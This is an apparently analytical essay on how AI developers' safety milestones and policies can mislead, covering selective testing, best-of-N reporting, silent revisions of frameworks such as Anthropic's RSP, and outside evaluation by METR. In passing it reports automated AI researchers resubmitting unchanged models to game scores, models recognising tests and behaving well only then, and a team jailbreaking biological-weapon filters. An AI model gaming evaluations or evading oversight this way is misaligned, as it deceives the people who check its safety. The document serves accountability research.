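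Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic's policy doesn't force its Risk Reports and roadmaps to be good. He expects outsiders to compare them with other companies' documents and press for improvement. This can work for public documents if other companies publish similar ones, but not for internal reports. A stronger remedy is to require the document to include a finding that could embarrass the developer. For example, instead of promising to publish a report on its monitoring, a developer could promise to publish the share of 100 staged sabotage attempts that its monitoring missed.

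### Choosing the test late and training for it

A developer that has seen how its system performs can build a test around the system's strengths. In the invented promise from the first section, auditors had to describe 16 of 20 hidden objectives correctly. Suppose they find 90% of the objectives that a trigger phrase activates, but only 40% of those that appear as a subtle tendency. On a test with ten of each, they would find 13 on average and usually fail. On a test with 16 triggered objectives and four subtle ones, they would find 16 on average. The promise did not specify the mix, so the developer could choose the second test and raise the score without improving the auditing method.

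The plan should therefore state the categories and their proportions. The outside institute should choose the individual objectives after the developer has settled on its method, and keep them secret until the test.

A developer can overfit to even a well-designed test. A team that knows its monitor will face 20 kinds of sabotage can train the monitor on those 20 kinds, and its score will then rise faster than its ability to catch anything else. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked with a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. In alignment work, such training may also teach the model to recognise the test and behave well only during it.

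One remedy is to use two tests of the same risk. The developer can practise on the first, while the institute reserves the second, which uses unfamiliar examples. If the tests are equally hard and a monitor catches 96% of attempts on the first but 70% on the second, much of the first score comes from familiarity. The second test also becomes familiar once the developer has studied the results, so the institute has to keep writing new ones.

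### Reporting the best run

A developer can pass a milestone by luck if it makes enough attempts. Suppose the milestone requires an auditing method to find at least 16 out of 20 hidden objectives, and the method finds each one with a probability of 65%. It has a 12% chance of passing in one attempt. If the developer makes five independent attempts and reports the best, the chance rises to 47%, and with ten it is 72%.

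Some of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of a better score. Companies have had similar opportunities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4, and reported that some companies could choose which of their private scores to make public. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor, and the ranking's operators disputed parts of the study. But the best of 27 noisy scores will usually overstate a model's quality, even if some versions are better than others.

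The invented promise also has this loophole. After a failure, the developer may not cite its audits until it passes "a repeat test", but the promise does not limit the number of repeats. With two separate attempts, the 65% method has a 22% chance of passing at least once. The chance would be 3% if the developer had to find 32 of 40 objectives across both attempts. The institute should number each official attempt before it starts and publish them all.

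### Narrowing the scope

A developer can also restrict a claim to the risks, models or products where success is easiest, and outsiders may miss the restriction if it is in the small print. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, a critic said that jailbreaks took little effort and linked to one that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Another commenter replied that a footnote in Anthropic's announcement had limited its claim to biological weapons. A member of the team that had publicised the jailbreak said the team had missed the footnote because the rest of the announcement discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The team later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 person-hours, and reported the weakness, which was then fixed.

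Anthropic had disclosed the limit, and a company may have good reasons to protect against the worst weapons first. But a reader who read only the main text would have thought the claim was broader than it was.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of risks. Williams and Freund note that under version 3.0, Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A company with such a rule can leave out a troublesome internal model by judging that it adds little risk, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A safer rule would include every model that more than, say, 50 employees can use, and require the developer to list and explain any exceptions. The developer should also state the scope in the same sentence as the result, as in "our filter stopped 99% of biological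 weapons jailbreaks in our chat app, and we did not test other products".

### Publicising only the goals it met

A developer's overall record can be misleading even if each milestone is sound. A developer that privately sets ten goals and announces only the seven it met looks the same to outsiders as one that set seven goals and met them all.

Suppose a strong developer has an 80% chance of meeting each goal, a weak one has a 50% chance, and the outcomes are independent. An observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak. The developer then announces seven successes and mentions no failures. The table shows what the observer should conclude if they know how many goals the developer set.

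| Goals set | Chance that a weak developer meets at least seven | Chance that a strong developer meets at least seven | Belief that the developer is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 96% |
| 10 | 17% | 88% | 84% |
| 14 | 60% | Over 99% | 62% |
| 20 | 94% | Nearly 100% | 51% |

If the developer set 20 goals, the announcement is almost worthless as evidence, because even a weak developer would usually meet at least seven of them. An observer who assumes there were only seven goals will be 96% confident without good reason.

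Publishing every result gives a more accurate answer. Each success multiplies the odds that the developer is strong by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With seven successes and three failures, the odds are 1.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 1.7 to 1, so the observer should be 63% confident. The developer has to publish the whole list before it has any results. Otherwise it can drop the likely failures and present the rest as the original plan.

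Anthropic's roadmap largely avoids this problem because the company published its goals at the start. But if the redactions in the public version hide entire goals, Anthropic should at least publish how many there are and how many it has met.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long known about this kind of selection. A clinical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. If a drug does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Trial registries therefore ask researchers to name their main outcomes before the trial begins. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from the ones named in advance without disclosing the change.

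In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) measured how often clinical trials report outcomes that differ from those specified in advance. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the trials' registry entries or protocols. They found discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter asking for a correction in 58 of them (87%). On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

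These discrepancies may reflect carelessness or sensible changes rather than attempts to hide bad results. But they occurred in journals despite professional editors and public registries, which AI developers' milestones usually lack. Publishing a list in advance made switching detectable but did not stop it. Someone also has to compare the results with the list and be free to publish what they find. An outside reviewer could do this for AI milestones once a year, marking each goal as met, missed or unreported, and labelling any result that was not on the original list.

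### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

If crossing a capability threshold means stopping work, a company has a strong reason not to find that its model has crossed it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for abandoning its earlier policy. The next thresholds concerned more dangerous help with weapons and a dramatic acceleration of AI research, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then, short of pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company with, in his view, "little discernible public benefit", and he described the pressure this put on its judgement.

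This pressure is more dangerous when the evidence is unclear, because people can choose the more convenient conclusion without misreporting any results. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not establish that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

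Anthropic took the more cautious option in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections without having established that its model needed them. But it was able to put those protections in place, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done if caution had required a pause of several years.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post, whom Mowshowitz identifies as aysja, drew the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. Aysja argued that this pressure "should seriously call Anthropic's ability to self-govern into question", and objected that Anthropic had responded by committing to even less. On this view, a conflict of interest discredits the company as a judge but does not justify dropping the threshold. An outside judge is the obvious remedy, though aysja did not explicitly propose one. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help suitable reviewers become established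 by committing to work with them.

Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He does not think this kind of pressure implies a failure of governance. An outside judge would still help, because someone with no stake in the company's next model would feel much less of that pressure.

The judge would still face ambiguous evidence, so the plan needs a default for unclear cases. For example, the developer could treat a threshold as crossed unless the judge finds good evidence that it was not. Another problem is that the developer might ignore the verdict. Another commenter could not imagine Anthropic withholding a model because METR or UK AISI said it was too dangerous to deploy.

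An outside judge would also leave Karnofsky's main objection unanswered, which is that a pause by one company could be a bad idea even if its model had crossed the threshold. But that objection is to the pause, and a developer can choose a different consequence. It can keep the threshold, let an outsider decide when its models have crossed it, and commit to a response it is willing to accept, such as publishing within 30 days which protections are missing and why it is continuing. Anthropic moved partly in this direction, since its policy still has thresholds and its Risk Reports must address gaps in its protections, but it still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

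Mowshowitz quotes comments to *Time* in which Chris Painter of METR gave another reason to keep clear thresholds. He worried that without them, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. An independent finding that a model has crossed a threshold would provide such a moment, even if no pause followed.

### When a fixed test turns out to be bad

Most of these remedies require a developer to set something in advance, such as the baseline, the mix of questions, the number of attempts or the list of goals. But a developer that sets every detail in advance cannot drop a test it later finds to be bad. In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, written when Claude 3 Opus was among its newest models, Anthropic reported that working quickly with experts helped it notice when a test's difficulty was "poorly calibrated" or a task had little to do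 with the actual threat.

A fixed goal can also draw effort away from better work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's security standard led it to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect many ordinary improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. A more precise standard could have made this worse.

Clinical researchers can change a registered outcome if they record the change and the reason, preferably before they see the data. A developer could withdraw a test in the same way before running it on a new model, and keep the goal on its list marked "withdrawn". Suppose the developer in the earlier example met seven goals, missed two and withdrew one. An observer who accepts the reason and ignores the withdrawn goal should be 81% confident that the developer is strong, while one who suspects an excuse and counts the goal as a failure should be 63% confident.

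Sometimes a developer discovers that a test is bad only by looking at the results, for instance when a model's reasoning shows that the model recognised the test. A ban on withdrawing tests after seeing the results would force the developer to keep a result it knows means little. The plan could allow an exception if the developer also gives up every pass it has claimed on the same test.

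## Rewriting and reinterpreting milestones

Developers can withdraw a single bad test, but they also rewrite whole policies, and an outsider who has only the latest version may not know that the developer once promised more. Some rewriting is necessary, but a developer that expects to miss a milestone can also change it to avoid missing it. The new document may look the same whether the change was necessary or evasive.

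### Seven ways to weaken a promise

A published commitment can weaken in at least seven ways. Several examples below come from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks.

| Change | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold | The duty starts at a higher level of capability | In July 2026, Anthropic added a second comparison to its threshold for automated AI research |
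| Redefined term | The same words cover less | In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against any sophisticated insiders |
| Later date | The developer has longer, or acts less often | Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six |
| Removal | The duty disappears | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |
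| Move to a non-binding document | The words survive as advice | Anthropic turned protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Weaker verb | The developer may act but does not have to | Google DeepMind's safety cases went from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| New account of the old words | The text stays the same but the company says it meant less | OpenAI described its compute pledge for superintelligence alignment as covering safety work across the company |

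Anyone who has both versions of a document can find a changed threshold, date or verb. When a company reinterprets a milestone without changing its wording, the shift is harder to catch, because outsiders have to remember how the company used to describe the milestone.

### How many changes do developers disclose?

A *silent revision* is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. That account may be a list of changes, an announcement, or a *redline* (a copy of the document with every edit marked).

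Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or newly added each of 710 commitments. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Meta made this last kind of change in 2026, when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model.

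Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the account shows that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

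lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose an invented company makes five changes to its framework.

| Change | What the company's account contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, not every three | "We now test every six months instead of every three" | Announced |
| The board will review every release | "We added board review" | Announced |
| Outside testers "may" get access, no longer "will" | "We refined our approach to outside testing" | Partially announced |
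| No more promise to publish failed tests | Nothing | Silent |
| Higher threshold for pausing training | Nothing | Silent |

The strict rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 2/5, or 40%. Both depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If the company had promised to publish the number, type and date of its failed tests, and the coder counted these as three commitments, there would be seven changes and the strict rate would rise to 5/7, or 71%.

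In the real frameworks, Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight pairs for which the developer had published an account. Developers announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% under the strict rate, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% under the lenient rate, which does not. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. The other four pairs have no rate because they belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

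Developers mostly loosened their existing commitments. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 material changes to these commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. This share excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those were improvements, the share would fall to 48% of all changes. The 75% is therefore good evidence about what happens to existing commitments, but it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

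Under the strict standard, developers did not disclose 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu estimates about a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but the test wrongly treats changes in the same document as independent. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. Under the lenient standard, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the topics of both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. For example, Microsoft listed "adjusting the update cadence" among its changes but did not say that it had halved how often it promised to discuss improvements.

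Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its RSP announced only 28 of 86 material changes, even though it runs to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count. Listing all 86 changes at 40 words each would have taken about 3,400 words.

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and language models coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass and repeated it three times, while Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes for what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 for whether the developer had announced it. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%,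 so the strict rate is more robust.

Anthropic's models also judged Anthropic's disclosures alongside its competitors'. The results do not obviously favour the company, whose two revisions in the main analysis had strict rates of 56% and 67%. Zhu does not compare the results with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. Omitting a change from a list of changes does not show intent either, since the people who write the list may simply describe what they set out to change.

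### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps all of them on one page, with redlines for five of the eight revisions, so outsiders can follow a single promise through the whole series.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic did not yet know what the higher levels should require, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It dropped this milestone in version 2.1, in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections within two months, so it had dropped the original promise shortly before it would have come due. It did record the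 change and its reason in the policy's changelog.

Anthropic's policy has always contained an exception for the behaviour of competitors, and that exception has broadened. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

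In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. The change from the old policy matters most when the evidence about competitors is poor, which Anthropic expects in many cases. Anthropic is now free to continue when there is doubt, whereas the old policy kept the stronger protections in place.

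Anthropic changed its pause commitment in two steps. In 2023, it wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. A year later, it wrote that if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, where the company instead said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change was smaller than it appears from the two quotations, because interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards, and the policy still required a pause in training in some cases as late as version 2.2.

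Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment, this time with a long public explanation. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. It did so in November 2026, delaying its next pretraining run, and Scripps News reported on 30 November that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. But its policy did not require either step when safety work was unfinished, so Anthropic could have carried on without breaking a promise.

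Anthropic has several times rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table's right-hand column applies the later versions to an invented case. In this case, one unit is the amount of AI progress in an average year from 2018 to 2024. Progress today would run at 1.2 units a year without help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate ever seen without such help is 1.5 units a year.

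| Version | Threshold | Rate of progress that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI scaling | Not comparable |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | 2.0 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate expected without AI help | 2.4 |
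| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI help | 3.0 |

Progress at 2.6 units would meet the threshold in versions 3.0 and 3.1, but not in version 3.4. If the fastest sustained rate had been 1.2 or lower, the July revision would not have changed the figure. In the same revision, Anthropic changed the condition that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration to say that it "seems likely to lead" to it, which is also harder to meet. Version 3.1, however, added a second way to reach the threshold, through the replacement of staff.

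Anthropic's descriptions of these changes were less clear than the texts. In its public log, it wrote that the April updates did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog inside version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it wrote that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". Zhu separately traced this revision and found five material changes: four weakenings and one addition. All five were marked in the redline, but Anthropic did not fully announce two of them in the written summaries. In the log, Anthropic explained the July change only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying that the threshold had become harder to reach.

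Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to write an *affirmative case* if a model crossed the lower of the two research thresholds. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

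Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the affirmative case. Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold, and it covers misalignment in its own Risk Reports. These reports are broader than the affirmative case in one respect, because they appear every few months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. They are also less demanding, because Anthropic can conclude in a report that the risk is high and still justify going ahead. Anthropic dropped the threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it, but the timing is weak evidence of evasion because Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, long before Opus 4.6 existed.

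### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Some of Anthropic's commitments moved to a different document. In December 2025, the company issued a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from the voluntary RSP. Version 2.2 of the RSP had called for plans that included sample-based audits of security controls and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage. The closest text Zhu found is the compliance framework's statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of version 3.0, so a reader would have to know about both documents to find it.

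The compliance framework has a good changelog, with a short entry for each version. But when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had taken the three earlier versions offline, so nobody could check the changelog against them. Keeping two documents consistent is also difficult. Anthropic changed the RSP's threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026 but didn't update the compliance framework to match until 24 July, so the two documents had different definitions for 16 days.

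Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, calling the compliance framework a "weaker" alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". This matters because many of the risks that the RSP addresses arise inside the company, before release. A regulator that enforced only the compliance framework could leave Anthropic to decide whether to keep the RSP's promises about internal models.

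### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Zhu's appendix prints the old and new wording of revisions by other developers. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. The April 2025 version omits that sentence, and its nearest equivalent leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI's published list of twelve changes omits this one.

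OpenAI may have kept giving outsiders access in practice. In the same list, it also disclosed a more controversial change that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The omission is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was trying to hide bad news. But an auditor who started from the 2025 text would not know to ask whether government access had continued.

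Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The February 2025 version of its framework described a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". By September 2025, the framework described a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

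The new definition is less precise because it has no number and no base period. Zhu counted this change because it removed the definition's numerical anchor, although the developer could reply that "2x" was only an example, and Zhu's rules usually treat changes to examples as immaterial. The shorter verb may matter more, because a model that could double the speed of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would have met the old definition but not the new one. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, went the other way overall, strengthening more existing commitments than it weakened.

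### The dispute over version 3.0

Besides citing the ambiguity of its thresholds, Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that one company could not keep the promises attached to the higher levels. It cites RAND, which judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

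Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic and prefer the candid one, which was to drop the pause commitment and explain why. Keeping the commitment and honouring it would, in Anthropic's view, have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. Keeping it but using the footnote about competitors would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund also give Anthropic credit for leaving its existing protections in place.

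Critics reply that people had relied on the earlier wording. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers drew on them. Even Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause commitment and failed to correct it. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

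People still disagree about what the old policy meant. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had made every commitment conditional in principle. Karnofsky described the pause commitments as "implied", while others maintain that they were stronger. Most readers probably could not have worked out from a footnote whether a promise was conditional, given that the company and sympathetic experts cannot agree on it.

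Anthropic's own account also weakens the claim that it learned something new. In its 2026 announcement, it wrote that it had recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by then. The new information by 2026 was that governments were moving slowly. This is a fair reason to revise a promise, but Anthropic could have written in 2023 that the higher levels depended on government help.

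Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks suggests that it could have kept a smaller promise than the one it dropped. Instead of choosing between an unlimited pause and none, it could have committed, for example, to pause for up to three months if an outside reviewer found its protections inadequate. The six-week delay is not evidence that Anthropic could have survived a pause of several years, which it feared the old policy might require.

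### Rules for changing a promise

Good rules for revision would make honest corrections easy and evasive ones visible.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline helps but is not enough, because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted duty. The developer should also give a reason for each change. The most useful reason is something the company has learned since making the commitment.

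Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, contains a good test case. The company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. Doubling a time limit just after missing it looks like evasion. But Anthropic reported the miss itself, and it explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. An entry in the form that Zhu recommends, with an invented starting date, might read:

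> We have lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six, which is a weaker requirement. We made the change because frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing, and we finished our last round three days late. The new interval applies to models whose training begins after 15 December 2024.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. Sixty days' notice of a weaker commitment would be enough for critics to read it and for the company to answer them. Stronger commitments could take effect immediately.

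The other rule is that a developer should not change a test after it has begun. Each model would have to meet the version of the policy in force when its training started. This would remove most of the suspicion about timing, because a developer that found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold could not escape the threshold by rewriting the policy two weeks later. If the old rule proved dangerous, the developer could still add protections.

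These rules should also cover reinterpretation. If a company decides that an old promise meant less than readers thought, it should publish that reading as a change, with the same notice and reasons as any other change. When the wording is unclear, outsiders can interpret it against the company, as courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them.

Someone has to check whether a developer follows the rules. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu's public collection stores each document with a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. This helps detect edits when a developer replaces a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such cases, most of them trivial. But in March 2025, Meta removed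 a few words from its framework without changing the version number, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Trackers work best when developers keep old versions online, as Anthropic does with the RSP and the original wording of its roadmap goals.

Finally, a developer should need approval from someone outside its management to weaken a commitment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. Anthropic could let those reviewers veto any change that weakens a commitment. Disputes over which changes qualify should be manageable, because Zhu's coders agreed closely on what had happened to each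 commitment. A change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another could count as weakening it, as it does in Zhu's study.

Companies will promise less if they cannot easily take a promise back, but an end date would reduce this problem. A developer could commit to a pause rule for 18 months, with outside approval needed to weaken it during that time, and then publicly renew it, replace it or let it lapse. If Anthropic had written its 2023 pause commitment this way, it would have had to say publicly by March 2025 whether it still thought the commitment was workable.

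## Checking progress claims when the evidence is confidential

Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, but it is harder to check whether a developer's monitoring caught 95 of 100 staged attacks, because the evidence is on the company's own computers. If nobody outside the company can check that evidence, the claim is only an assertion. Still, the company may have good reasons to keep the evidence confidential. A full account of the attacks would help real attackers, training records could show competitors how to build a stronger model, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test.

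Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators also have material to protect, such as test questions that developers must not see. They call this two-sided problem "mutual privacy". Attackers can also steal confidential data that developers give evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Still, a developer that hesitates to give its training records to a small nonprofit is not necessarily hiding bad results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to look inside models, with safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data.

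### When secrecy is merely convenient

The topic of confidential information does not show whether keeping it secret is legitimate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past negotiations, who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

One way to judge a redaction is to ask what harm publishing each detail would do. Suppose a developer's monitoring misses 30 of 100 staged attacks. Publishing a description of those 30 attacks would be dangerous until the developer has fixed the weaknesses. The number 30 is much less useful to an attacker, who would learn only that an attack might work. If the developer publishes its score when it catches 98 attacks but calls the score confidential when it catches 70, the secrecy protects the developer's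 reputation. A developer can make its redactions more credible by publishing rounded figures, setting an end date for each redaction, and applying the same rule to good and bad results.

When METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that details about what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is serious, because a list of the research methods that worked best would be useful to any competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration led to a particular redaction.

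### Five levels of assurance

A developer can offer outsiders more than its own word without publishing everything. The arrangements below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who publishes | Who can block publication | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed company statement | The claim, and who vouches for it | The developer | The developer | All the evidence |
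| Redacted report | The argument and some evidence | The developer | The developer | Redacted passages, and anything the developer left out |
| Outside review of the redactions | The same, plus an opinion on what is missing | The developer and the reviewer | The developer, as far as the contract allows | Evidence that was never in the full report |
| Auditor's opinion | A conclusion about a stated claim, with some reasons | The auditor | The developer, as far as the contract allows | Anything outside the agreed question |
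| Embedded evaluator | Findings from continuing work inside the company | The evaluator | The developer, as far as the contract allows | Systems and staff the evaluator cannot reach or has no time for |

A signature makes somebody responsible for a claim, though it adds no evidence. An executive who signs "I have seen the results for all 20 models" has more to lose from a false claim than the unnamed writer of a company blog post.

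A redacted report lets readers see how much of an argument depends on hidden material, but not what the developer left out before redaction. An outside reviewer with the full version can partly make up for this. METR (2026) received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. It judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence.

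Such a review can be unfavorable to the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected particularly to a survey about how staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic was planning to change the public report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. Without the original, readers could not have told which problems METR had found in the version Anthropic first published.

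An auditor checks a specific claim instead of a finished report. Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming* (secretly working against their developers), argues for this arrangement. A third party can examine sensitive material inside the company and report only its conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without disclosing secrets. The weakness is that the parties have to agree on the claim, and the public learns only whether that claim holds. If an auditor confirms that "training did not reward deception in model A", the public still learns nothing about model B.

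An embedded evaluator does not always tell the public more than an auditor does. Evaluators who work inside a company may learn a great deal, but if they need permission to publish, they may tell outsiders very little.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access close to that of an employee. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

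Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the categories that Anthropic can redact include risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

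These terms seem to have improved during negotiations. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open.

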